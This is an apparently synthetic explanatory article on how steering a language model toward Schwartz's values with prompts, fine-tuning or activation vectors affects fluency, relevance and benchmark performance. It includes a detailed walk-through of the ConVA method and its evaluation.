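# Does steering a language model toward a value degrade its fluency and general performance, and how is that measured?

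## What steering toward a value changes, and what it can damage

A large language model writes by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Steering means deliberately changing that process so that the answers favor a value, such as security or benevolence. An operator can steer with the prompt, with further training, or by changing the numbers the model computes as it produces an answer. Any of these methods can make the model worse at writing grammatical sentences, responding to what the user asked, or doing arithmetic.

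Strong steering usually does some damage, and how much depends on the method, the steering strength and what the tester measures. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two models from Google's Gemma 2 family. Increasing the strength generally increased both the intended effect and the damage. No method that changes a model's internal numbers had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage overall.

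Gentle steering can leave a model's general performance almost unchanged. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) found no significant change on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, when they steered Meta's Llama 2 Chat. But they had already ruled out stronger steering because it made the model's open-ended answers worse.

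Steering can also reduce performance on benchmarks that weren't used to choose its settings. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters toward behaviours such as flattery and refusal, using settings meant to keep losses on MMLU and two other benchmarks within three percentage points. Under those settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 points on average. That average is uncertain because Raj used only 64 problems, and the confidence interval included zero change in 42 of the 56 conditions.

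### What counts as a value

Studies of value steering often take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, he defines a value as a desirable goal that holds across situations, varies in importance and guides a person's choices. A value is therefore broader than a rule about one kind of act, and its importance is relative to that of other values. Nearly everyone likes to be safe, but people differ in what they will give up for safety, so a test of a model's values has to include a choice, such as one between a steady job and a risky venture.

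Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values. The table follows their order around a circle, where universalism, in the bottom row, is next to self-direction, in the top row.

| Value | Central goal |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society |
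| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society |
| Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break norms |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature |

Neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle are compatible because one action tends to serve both. For example, someone who seeks personal success (achievement) often gains authority (power). Values far apart on the circle conflict, as when seeking novelty undermines old customs. Schwartz summarises the circle as two oppositions: power and achievement against universalism and benevolence, and self-direction and stimulation against security, conformity and tradition. Hedonism is related to both achievement and stimulation.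 Samples from 67 nations support this structure, and Schwartz (2022) later called conflicts such as power against universalism near-universal.

The circle roughly predicts which other values should shift when a model is steered toward one. If steering toward tradition also lowers stimulation, the model is changing much as a person would who came to care more about tradition. A fall in conformity would be harder to explain. However, the theory describes people, and language models match it only partly. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) found a rank correlation of at most 0.51 between the circle and the arrangement of value directions inside a model.

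### Prompt, fine-tuning, steering vector

The simplest way to steer a model is to put an instruction before the user's question, such as "answer as someone who puts security first". This leaves the model itself unchanged. Yang and colleagues had another language model write a short steering text of this kind for each target. Prompting takes little effort, but it has no setting for how strongly it steers. An operator who wants slightly more emphasis on security has to reword the prompt and test the result.

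Fine-tuning continues the model's training on example answers that favour the value. This changes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns input into output, so the effect applies to every later prompt. A variant called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs less computing power because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to them.

A steering vector works on the activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 each list holds 4,096 numbers. One layer hands its list to the next, and engineers call this running state the residual stream. The operator picks a layer and adds a second list of the same length:

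h′ = h + α·v

Here h is the original activations, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. Setting α to zero leaves the model unsteered, and a negative α steers it away from the value. Steering does not change the model's weights. The remaining layers process the modified state and produce the probabilities for the next token (*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, 2026).

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats fine-tuning and steering vectors as changes to the same calculation. Many steps inside a model multiply the incoming activations h by a weight matrix W and add a constant vector b, giving Wh + b. LoRA, a fine-tuning method, changes W, so the size and direction of its effect depend on h, and therefore on what the model is reading. A steering vector changes only b, so it shifts the result in the same way whether the model is reading a question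 about job security or an algebra problem, unless someone builds in a way to switch it off.

### How to build a steering vector

In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built a steering vector from only two short prompts, "Love" and "Hate". They ran the model on each prompt, recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" ones. Adding the resulting vector changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love.

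A single pair of prompts differs in many ways besides the intended one, and all of them end up in the vector. Panickssery and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs, a method they call contrastive activation addition, or CAA. It goes as follows:

1. Take a question with two answer options, A and B, one showing the behaviour and the other its opposite.
2. Append the letter of the matching answer, run the model, and record the activations at that letter in the chosen layer.
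3. Do the same with the letter of the opposite answer.
4. Subtract the opposite-answer activations from the matching-answer activations, and average the differences over all N questions.

In symbols, with h⁺ for the matching answer and h⁻ for its opposite:

v = (1/N) · Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Because both runs use the same question, most of what is unrelated to the behaviour cancels out. During generation, CAA adds the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer to choose where to add it, and the effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. When they added a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) at that layer, the model welcomed a user's plan to eat only dessert, but when they subtracted it, the model politely advised against the diet.

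The other common recipe trains a classifier. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, collected texts that express one of Schwartz's values and matching texts that express its opposite, and fitted a linear classifier to the model's activations on them:

P(value | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which can be read as a probability. This probability rises fastest in the direction of the weights w, and Jin and colleagues use that direction, scaled to length one, as the steering vector. CAA uses the line between the averages of the two groups of texts, while the classifier is trained to find the direction that best separates the groups.

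Both methods pick up any difference between the two groups, including unintended ones. When Jin and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o for texts about security, the word "digital" appeared repeatedly in only one group, so a vector from those texts would have pushed partly toward computer security.

### Why a push can spoil the text

The activations that carry a leaning toward security also carry the grammar of the unfinished sentence, the facts the model has recalled and the user's task, so steering toward security affects these too. A small steering push keeps the activations within the range that occurred in training, but a large one produces combinations that the later layers were never trained to process, and they process them badly.

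The damage can look trivial at first, as in Jin and colleagues' example of a CAA-steered model that recommends "traditional holays". Steering adds the vector again at each new token, so the disturbance can build up over a long answer. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes steered activations that drift away from natural ones in size or direction, after which the text becomes less fluent and starts to repeat itself.

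Activations are larger in some layers than in others, so Raj measures the strength of a push by dividing the length of the added vector by the typical length of the activations it is added to. This ratio closely tracked the loss in predictive accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.82 across the settings Raj tested on ordinary text.

Xu and colleagues formalized this explanation mathematically. They measured how strongly a model preferred answers that fit the target over answers that opposed it, and separately how much probability it gave to sensible answers of either kind. As steering strength increased, the preference rose linearly at first and then flattened. The probability of a sensible answer was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. They found similar curves when they scaled up LoRA updates and other weight changes, so the pattern is not limited to steering vectors.

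A formula that assumes the activations are leaving their familiar range fits these curves very well, but it has several adjustable parameters on each side of zero, so the good fit is weak evidence about the cause. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It used a second network that models natural activations to correct the steered activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The correction improved the trade-off between concept strength and fluency, as one would expect if unnatural activations were causing the harm.

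### Five questions about a steered model

To measure the effect of steering, testers need to compare the steered model with the same model unsteered, using the same prompts and decoding settings (the rules for picking each token from the probabilities). The unsteered model also makes mistakes and may already favour the target value, so only the difference between the two is an effect of steering.

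Testers usually score open-ended answers with a judge model, a language model that rates another model's answers against written criteria. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate how clearly each answer expressed the target, on a scale of 0, 1 or 2. A judge model is fast and cheap, but its scores need to be checked against human ratings. Raj used a judge model and acknowledges not having made this check.

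Perplexity needs no judge. It records how improbable a text of T tokens looks to a scoring model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log P(token | tokens before it) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the scoring model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Turner and colleagues used a model to score steered text. On one set of prompts, their love-minus-hate vector raised perplexity from 19.3 to 48.0, so the steered text was much less predictable. Raj instead measured the steered model's perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia articles and found it 6.63% higher than before steering, so the model had become worse at predicting normal prose. The two increases measure different things and can't be compared directly. A lower perplexity isn't always better either, since text that keeps repeating one phrase is highly predictable.

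A tester can use these tools to ask five questions, and a steered model may do well on some and badly on others. In an invented example, an operator steers a model toward security, and a user asks whether to leave a permanent job to open a bakery. The model replies: "A calm life begins with a locked door. Test your smoke alarms every month, and never lend your keys to a stranger." The model still scores as well as before on a knowledge benchmark, but it now advises people against taking in a neighbour whose house has flooded, though the unsteered model recommended it.

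| Question | Term | The invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer favour the value? | Control success rate: the share of answers that do | Yes |
| Is the text grammatical and natural? | Fluency | Yes |
| Does it address what the user asked? | Instruction relevance | No, it ignores the job and the bakery |
| Can the model still do unrelated tasks? | General performance | Yes, on the benchmark tried |
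| Have other values stayed put? | Spillover: a side effect on values other than the target | No, benevolence has dropped |

Scores that merge these questions lose information. Xu and colleagues count a garbled restaurant review as the same kind of failure as a fluent Python script written in place of the review, although the two need different fixes. Yang and colleagues report each measure separately. To choose a steering strength, they also combine expression of the target, relevance and fluency into a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero. The bakery answer would get zero, the same score as gibberish. A plain average of its scores of 2, 2 and 0 would give it 1.33 out of 2, even though it is of no use to the person who asked.

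One measure cannot safely substitute for another. *Steering at the Source* (2026) tracked the coherence of steered answers alongside scores for knowledge and fluency, and found that drops in those scores did not predict when the answers would become incoherent.

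## A complete measurement worked through: the ConVA experiment

In a July 2025 paper, Jin and colleagues tested their steering method, Controlled Value Vector Activation (ConVA), for control, fluency, benchmark accuracy and resistance to opposing prompts. In the abstract, they claim the highest control success rate across Schwartz's ten values "without hurting LLM performance and fluency". Their results support the fluency claim if fluency means grammar, but the performance claim depends almost entirely on a classifier that switches the steering off.

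### Matched texts for each value

To measure the bias toward computer security, Jin and colleagues listed the 25 most frequent words in each group of GPT-4o's first texts, leaving out common function words. Only three words were on both lists. "Digital", "online" and "financial" were frequent only in the texts that favoured security, so a classifier could have told the groups apart by topic alone.

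To avoid this, they had GPT-4o write the texts in pairs with the same scenario and sentence structure. In the first text someone acts on the value, and in the second the person does the opposite. The second text also had to present that choice as justified, presumably so that the classifier would not learn to separate approval from disapproval. Four versions of the prompt (first or third person, statement or question) produced 25 pairs each, or 100 pairs per value. In the new security texts, the two sides shared 17 of their 25 most frequent words. The remaining words mostly concerned the value itself, such as "safe" on one side and "unpredictability" on the other.

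Three people checked a sample of 200 texts and judged 98%, 99% and 95% of them suitable. Vectors built from the matched texts also gave more control than vectors built from the unmatched texts.

Some values need more examples than others. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B, using only 80% of the pairs made no difference for hedonism or stimulation, but control fell by about 13% to 40% for achievement and power.

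Some of the topic bias may have survived the matching. Jin and colleagues examined what the vectors represented by finding the tokens each one most promoted in Meta's Llama 3 8B. The benevolence vector gave several forms of "volunteer". The security vector gave "diligence" and "awareness", but also "Installing" and "/security", which seem more related to software than to personal safety. This is weak evidence either way, because the vectors came from layer 31, which is near the end of the model and is not a layer ConVA steers.

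### The smallest push that reaches the threshold

ConVA trains the linear classifier described earlier, sigmoid(w·h + b), at each layer and takes the steering vector v from it. CAA uses one fixed steering strength, but ConVA calculates the smallest strength, for each token at each layer, that raises the classifier's probability to a chosen threshold, P₀.

That push has an exact formula. Adding α·v to the activations changes the number inside the sigmoid to:

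w·(h + α·v) + b = (w·h + b) + α·‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w, and it appears because v points in the same direction as w and has length one. The probability reaches P₀ when the right-hand side equals logit(P₀) = ln(P₀ / (1 − P₀)), the inverse of the sigmoid. Solving for α gives:

α = (logit(P₀) − (w·h + b)) / ‖w‖

If the probability is already at or above P₀, ConVA sets α to zero.

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, which has a logit of 2.20, and ‖w‖ is 2. If the classifier's current logit (w·h + b) for one token is −1.0, a probability of about 0.27, the push is (2.20 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.60. The table compares this with other cases.

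| Case | Logit before steering | Threshold | Push α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans away from the value | −1.0 | 0.9 | 1.60 |
| Already leans toward it | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Already past the threshold | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Leans away, stricter threshold | −1.0 | 0.99 | 2.80 |

A fixed strength of 1.60 would push the second token more than four times as far as needed, and would also push the third, which needs no push. If steering does damage by moving activations outside their usual range, avoiding that excess should reduce the damage to the text.

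The push is only the smallest that meets a given threshold, though, and Jin and colleagues set the thresholds by rule of thumb. For Llama 2 7B Chat, they range from 0.88 for conformity to 0.975 for security. Their general rule allows thresholds as high as 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, depending on the model and the value. In the example above, the highest threshold would raise the push from 1.60 to about 17.8. Choosing a threshold therefore still means choosing how strongly to steer.

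A high probability from the classifier also doesn't guarantee that an answer expresses the value. Jin and colleagues steered the layers where the classifier was more than 90% accurate, but they measured that accuracy on matched pairs of texts from GPT-4o. *Model vs. User* (2026) trained similar linear classifiers for the ten values on three annotated datasets. They reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of texts by value. Accuracy and AUROC aren't directly comparable, but values appear harder to detect in texts that aren't matched in pairs.

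### Where ConVA steers, and when it stays off

ConVA steers at every token position, including the user's prompt, and in every layer where the classifier is accurate enough, except the last five. It steers the layers in order, so each adjustment accounts for the earlier ones. Jin and colleagues found that steering many layers gave better control than steering one, but that steering the last five tended to make the text less fluent. They assume, but did not test, that those layers arrange the output words and no longer process the value.

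The last component is a gate, a classifier that scores the prompt for the target value. If the score is below a second threshold, every push is zero and the model behaves exactly like the unsteered model.

Jin and colleagues used an existing value detector as their gate, taken from *Adam-Smith at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Schroter, Dementieva and Groh, 2023). The detector won a competition for finding values in short arguments, but the task is hard. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed values and false alarms, was 0.56 overall, and only 0.25 for hedonism and 0.32 for stimulation. The overall score fell to 0.25 on arguments taken from New York Times texts about COVID-19, so the detector may also be less accurate on users' everyday questions.

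The gate thresholds may reflect this weakness. For Llama 2 7B Chat, Jin and colleagues set them at 0.6 for achievement, 0.02 for stimulation and 0.007 for hedonism. The last two are so low that they suggest the detector gives small scores even to questions that clearly involve excitement or pleasure. A low threshold catches those questions but makes it easier for unrelated prompts to trigger steering.

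### The questions and the judges

For the main test, the researchers used GPT-4o to write 100 open-ended questions for each of the ten values. Each question describes a choice between an action that serves the value and one that doesn't. For example, one hedonism question is whether Sarah should spend her bonus on a luxurious vacation or save it for her child's education. The researchers sorted the questions by type of situation and checked them by hand.

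They compared ConVA with the unsteered model and three other ways of steering:

- a prompt telling the model that it has a high level of the value, followed by a one-line definition
- CAA
- fine-tuning with LoRA on FULCRA, a dataset built on Schwartz's theory

GPT-4o also judged the answers. To measure control, it read the question, the answer and a definition of the value, then decided, yes or no, whether the answer leaned toward the choice the value favours.

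This is one of several ways to score control, and it counts a balanced answer as a failure. When a user asked whether to celebrate traditional holidays at the expense of modern ones, unsteered Llama 2 listed pros and cons. On questions like this, a method that made the model pick a side at random would raise the control success rate from near zero to about 50% without steering the model toward tradition.

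The ConVA experiment measured fluency by giving GPT-4o only the answer, with instructions to check for obvious grammatical problems and ignore whether the content was correct or complete. Without the question, GPT-4o couldn't detect off-topic answers.

GPT-4o therefore wrote the training texts and test questions and graded the answers. If it interprets security narrowly, the same narrow interpretation affects all three stages. Human raters can check the grading, but their ratings can't show which situations GPT-4o left out of the questions.

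### Control and fluency results

Jin and colleagues report that ConVA improved control of Llama 2 7B Chat by an average of 29.6% across the ten values. This improvement is relative, so a control success rate of 50% would rise to about 65%. For every value, at least 97% of ConVA's answers were fluent.

ConVA also had the highest control success rate for most values on the other models tested. The average relative gain was 98.5% on Vicuna 13B and 40.8% on Mistral 7B. For Llama 3 8B and five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the reported gains over the strongest alternative were between 13.8% and 41.2%.

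To check GPT-4o's verdicts, three human raters read the answers to 100 of the questions, ten for each value. Each rater scored answers from ConVA, CAA and prompting, all on Llama 2 7B Chat. The table gives the range across the three raters.

| Method | Control success rate | Fluency rate |
|---|---|---|
| ConVA | 0.79 to 0.87 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| CAA | 0.47 to 0.52 | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| Prompting | 0.30 to 0.43 | 0.99 to 1.00 |

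The raters agreed closely with each other, and GPT-4o matched their majority verdict on 94% of answers for control and 98% for fluency. ConVA's lead over CAA is also too large to be explained by the choice of the 100 questions they read. But there were only ten questions per value, which is too few to show much about any single value. The raters had a high-school level of English, so they could spot errors like "holays" but may have missed sentences that were correct but slightly unnatural.

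CAA made grammatical errors in about one answer in seven and still gave much less control than ConVA. ConVA clearly did better at the settings tested, but this doesn't show how CAA would have done at other steering strengths.

Prompting was as fluent as ConVA but had the weakest control of the three methods. The experiment used a single plain prompt template, though, so ConVA's advantage in control may be smaller against better-written prompts like those Yang and colleagues used.

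Fine-tuning did even worse, with average performance 70.3% below ConVA's on Llama 2. Jin and colleagues left it out of the tests on other models because of this result and the memory it needed.

### General performance with and without the gate

Jin and colleagues tested general performance on four MMLU subjects: jurisprudence, global facts, astronomy and business ethics. They chose these because they considered them unrelated to all ten values, although business ethics seems a doubtful choice. They ran Llama 2 7B Chat unsteered, with ConVA, and with ConVA but no gate.

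MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.25, and a model that scores 0.272 barely beats guessing. Subtracting 0.25 from each score shows how much of the model's ability remains after steering.

| Condition | Accuracy | Accuracy above chance | Share of unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.476 | 0.226 | 100% |
| ConVA without the gate | 0.272 | 0.022 | about 10% |
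| ConVA with the gate | 0.455 | 0.205 | about 91% |

Without the gate, steering removed about nine-tenths of the model's above-chance performance. Panickssery and colleagues saw no such loss with CAA. One likely reason is that they steered a single layer at a moderate strength, while ConVA steers many layers and also steers the question's tokens. Jin and colleagues don't report an MMLU score for CAA, so we can't tell from their study which method does more harm.

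The gate recovered most of the lost performance by switching ConVA off. Whenever the gate stays shut, the model runs without steering and scores the same as the unsteered model. The 0.455 therefore mostly measures how well the value detector classifies an astronomy question as unrelated to values.

Ungated steering lowered the score by 20.4 percentage points, and gated steering lowered it by 2.1. If steering did the same average damage each time it was applied, the gate opened on roughly 2.1 / 20.4, or 10%, of the questions. The four subjects contain only a few hundred questions, so some of the 2.1-point drop could also be sampling error.

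The larger uncertainty is about questions that should open the gate. A user might ask whether to keep her savings in a bank account or buy shares. The question involves security, so ConVA steers, but a useful answer also needs facts about interest, inflation and risk. The study doesn't test whether the model still gets such facts right while ConVA is steering it. The near-chance MMLU score is a reason for concern, but it may overstate the problem, because activations for an astronomy question probably start further from the security threshold than those for a question about savings, and so would need a larger push.

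Jin and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that steering compromises general capabilities and that the gate mitigates the loss. This describes their results more accurately than the abstract's phrase "without hurting".

### Prompts that argue against the value

Jin and colleagues also tested whether ConVA works when the prompt opposes the target value. They told Llama 2 7B Chat to play a person who violates that value, and then applied ConVA. They repeated the test with a prompt that favoured the value.

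The ConVA paper presents the results as a bar chart and describes them only in relative terms. Control was no worse with the opposing prompt than without it, and slightly better with the favourable prompt than with the opposing one. The paper concludes that ConVA can reverse a prompt's influence on the model's values.

The formula for the push helps explain why. Suppose the opposing prompt lowers the classifier's logit in the earlier example from −1.0 to −3.0. ConVA then increases the push from 1.60 to 2.60, and the logit still ends up at 2.20. A fixed steering vector would add the same amount with or without the opposing prompt, so the logit would end up lower with it. ConVA also repeats the calculation at each steered layer, so it can correct for any influence of the prompt that returns later in the model.

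This compensation may damage the text, because larger pushes are more likely to do so. For this test, Jin and colleagues report only control, so it isn't clear whether the answers stayed as fluent as before.

The researchers claim in the abstract that ConVA "ensures target values even with opposite and potentially malicious input prompts". But a role-play instruction is a mild form of attack, and they tested it on only one model. The instruction probably mentions the value or something close to it, which makes the gate more likely to open. An attacker could try a prompt that works against security without seeming to be about security, and if the gate stayed shut, ConVA would do nothing.

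### Off-topic answers, repetition and other values

The fluency test would have passed the invented bakery answer from the previous section, which was grammatical but useless. Off-topic answers can be a serious problem for other kinds of steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) scored relevance separately across 50 behaviours and found an average of 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompting baselines. A grammar check couldn't have detected off-topic answers from ConVA, though these scores don't show that there were any.

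A grammar check can also miss repetition, because a repeated sentence is still grammatical. In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) reused ConVA's matched-pair procedure and its smallest-push rule to generate answers from the viewpoint of different values. Only 0.7% of the output was gibberish, compared with 11.9% for averaged vectors like CAA's, which supports the claim that ConVA protects grammar. But the repetition rate was 17.3%, slightly higher than the 15.3% for averaged vectors and far above the 0.3% for a third method. Part of that gap may come from length, since the smallest-push rule also produced the longest answers.

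The ConVA experiment also did not measure spillover onto other values, because GPT-4o judged each answer only on the target value. There is some reason to expect spillover, because Jin and colleagues compared the ten value vectors in a middle layer of Llama 2 and found that different values often pointed in similar directions. Most of these were related values, as Schwartz's theory predicts, but security and self-direction, which the theory places in opposition, also pointed in similar directions. If the cosine similarity between those two vectors were 0.5 (an invented figure), a push of 1.60 toward security would also move the activations 0.80 toward self-direction. A separate test would be needed to show whether the model's answers would then favour more independence.

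Power remained harder to control than the other values. The other methods had similar trouble with it, so Jin and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in the models themselves, for example in what they learned about power from their training data.

The main tests all steer toward one value at a time, but an operator might want a model that gives security twice the weight of achievement. Jin and colleagues report that their preliminary attempts to combine values seemed to work poorly, because it was hard to make the text reflect the intended weights.

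## Measuring whether the model favours the value

Even with the same model and steering method, the gains in control that Jin and colleagues report for ConVA depend on which questions they asked the model, how they scored its answers, and what they compared the scores with.

### Dilemmas, open questions, questionnaires and multiple choice

A test of values should make the model choose between the target value and something else, and a dilemma such as the ConVA question about Sarah's bonus does this. But the tester has to decide in advance which option fits the value, and users' questions rarely offer such a clear choice.

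Open questions are closer to ordinary use. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) used 500 prompts from five existing collections, including an opinion survey and sets of moral dilemmas. Steering changed answers to prompts unrelated to the value about as much as answers to closely related ones, so a test can include questions that aren't obviously about the value. But a single question can't show whether the effect lasts. When Kim and colleagues gave two models an instruction about benevolence at the start of a 100-turn conversation, its influence gradually faded.

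Researchers can use questionnaires to compare a model with people. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told seven models to imagine being a person who cares greatly about one of Schwartz's ten values, such as power. The models then filled in the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, rating how much they resembled the people it describes. The relationships among the ten values were much like those in human samples, with similarity scores of 0.71 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match.

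This is weaker evidence of control than it looks, because the prompt and the questionnaire both describe people in terms of Schwartz's values, and a model can therefore do well just by matching one description to the other. Questionnaires about behaviour, such as giving to charity, are a harder test, though they still only record what the models say they would do. On five of these, the links between values and behaviour in the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with the human pattern.

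Multiple-choice questions are the cheapest option because they need no judge. The tester reads off the raw scores, or logits, that the model gives to the two possible answers and subtracts one from the other:

m = logit(answer that favours the value) − logit(opposite answer)

If the model has to pick one of the two answers, it picks the favoured one with probability sigmoid(m). If steering raises m from −4 to −2, that probability rises from 1.8% to 11.9%, more than sixfold, but the model will still usually give the opposite answer. If it always picks the more likely token, its output won't change.

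The gap is wider in free text. An option letter is one token, while a written answer may run to hundreds and can list pros and cons without choosing. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes from earlier studies that steering methods that work on multiple-choice tests show clear limits under more thorough evaluation. Kim and colleagues added steering vectors for Schwartz's values to Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and scored its written answers. They saw only limited control, even at the most effective strengths, though they tried this on only one model. Still, multiple choice is better suited to quick comparisons, for example between layers, than to showing what users will read.

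### Four ways to score an answer

Written answers need a scoring method, and each of the common ones tends to go wrong in its own way.

| Score | Strength | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no: does the answer favour the value? | Gives the control success rate directly | Treats a balanced answer as a failure, and faint support the same as strong support |
| A grade, such as 0, 1 or 2 | Registers partial success | Different judges use the scale differently |
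| Comparison with the unsteered answer | Picks up small changes | Doesn't show how large the change is, and the judge may prefer whichever answer comes first |
| A trained value classifier | Cheap and repeatable | May react to words associated with the value, and may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text |

A text's grade can depend on which model assigns it. Kim and colleagues had several language models rate 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values, from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to 10 (strongly supports it). The models disagreed on whether the score should be positive or negative for 48% of the texts. The highest and lowest ratings of the same text differed by 7.1 points on average.

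They then had the models rank texts against each other and calculated scores from the rankings. The average gap fell to 2.8 points and disagreement about the sign fell to 29%. The new scores also matched human labels better, putting 84.2% of pairs in the right order, compared with 77.4% for direct ratings.

A 29% disagreement about the sign is still high, and it affects yes/no judgements too, because they depend on where the judge draws the line between supporting and opposing a value. Comparing two answers doesn't require the judge to draw that line, but steered answers could win 90% of comparisons by adding one sentence about safety without changing their advice.

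### Subtracting the unsteered rate

Suppose a steered model favours security in 80% of its answers. Steering added 40 percentage points if the unsteered model did so in 40%, but only 2 if it already did so in 78%. The success rate is the same in both cases, though in the second almost all of it comes from the model's original training.

A gain of 2 points may also be due to chance. On 100 questions, a rate of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way. Asking the steered and unsteered models the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because the tester can count the answers that changed. A rise from 78 to 80 might mean that two answers changed toward the value and none changed away from it, or that twelve changed toward it and ten changed away. The second case would look much like random variation.

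Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, built this kind of counting into their score. They had Wizard-Vicuna 13B, a model without the usual safety training, write the next reply in 1,000 short dialogues. The baseline prompt asked only for a short response, while the value prompt asked for one that "aligns with the value" and then named the value. A trained value detector then checked for the value before and after the reply.

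Each dialogue falls into one of four groups: the reply adds the value (gained), keeps it (retained), removes it (lost), or leaves it absent (neutral). The score for a value is:

S = gained + retained − lost − 0.5 × neutral

For security, the value prompt produced 566 gains, 310 retained, 11 losses and 113 neutral cases, so S = 808.5. Abbo and Belpaeme rescale S to run from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible), which gives 0.88. The baseline prompt scored 0.55. Averaged over all ten values, the score rose from 0.57 to 0.83. The table shows four of the ten.

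| Value | Baseline prompt | Value prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Security | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Universalism | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Conformity | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

The value prompt increased the model's expression of self-direction far more than its expression of universalism, which was already present most of the time without the prompt. Comparing only the prompted scores would be misleading, because universalism scores well above self-direction there. Conformity started low and barely rose, so a high baseline can't explain its small gain.

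The value detector is the weak point of this study. It labels a text as supporting a value, opposing it or neither. In Abbo and Belpaeme's own check, it was right only 52% of the time for self-direction and 51% for security. Its overall F1 score was 0.66. Because the value prompt names the value, the model may repeat that word in its reply, and the detector could react to the word even if the advice hasn't changed. Abbo and Belpaeme acknowledge that the study's scoring also treats opposing a value the same as not mentioning it.

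### Asking for a little or a lot

A user may want a model to emphasise security slightly more without making every answer about it. To test whether models can follow such a request, Kim and colleagues used prompts at four levels, from "strongly rejects" the value to "strongly values" it. They tested ten models, most of them from 2025, on 32 values, duties and rights.

They scored the answers with the ranking method. First they built a library of reference texts for each value by having language models compare texts in pairs and choose the more supportive one. They assumed that each text has a hidden strength θ, and that the probability of text i winning against text j is:

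P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

Fitting this formula to all the comparisons gives each text a strength, rescaled to run from −10 to 10. To score a new answer, a judge model ranks it among five reference texts spread across that scale, then repeats this twice with other reference texts. An answer that consistently ranks below a text at 6 and above a text at 2 gets a score between 2 and 6. The steering gain is the steered answer's score minus the unsteered answer's.

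The gains varied widely between models. Microsoft's Phi-4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 changed little, especially when prompted to reject a value, while xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemma 3 changed a lot in both directions. The gains also varied between values. Hedonism was easy to raise but hard to lower. Security was already high in the unsteered answers, so it had little room to rise and mostly fell.

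In one set of results, models that Kim and colleagues told to reject conformity still had an average conformity score of 4.7, compared with 7.1 for models told to value it. If they had only told models to value conformity, the scores would have been high without showing how little the instruction changed them. For benevolence, the corresponding averages were −3.3 and 6.5, so the instruction had a clear effect.

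Kim and colleagues fit the scale separately for each value, so a 5 for security doesn't represent the same amount of support as a 5 for hedonism. Refusals can also be mistaken for weak steering. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play someone who rejects the well-being of people close to them, and refusals across the models became more common as the prompts became more negative. Kim and colleagues counted refusals separately, which distinguishes them from failed attempts to follow an instruction.

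### Missing the target and moving off it

A model can change the requested attribute by the wrong amount, and it can also change attributes nobody asked it to change. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) separate these two errors by treating each text as a point with one coordinate for each attribute they measure. A request specifies a movement from the original text to a target, and the steering error is the distance between the target and the text the model writes.

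They split the error into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it:

miscalibration = error along the requested direction / length of the requested movement

orthogonality = error at right angles to it / length of the actual movement

Miscalibration covers both overshoot and undershoot. Orthogonality is 0 if the model moves only along the requested direction and 1 if all its movement is perpendicular to that direction.

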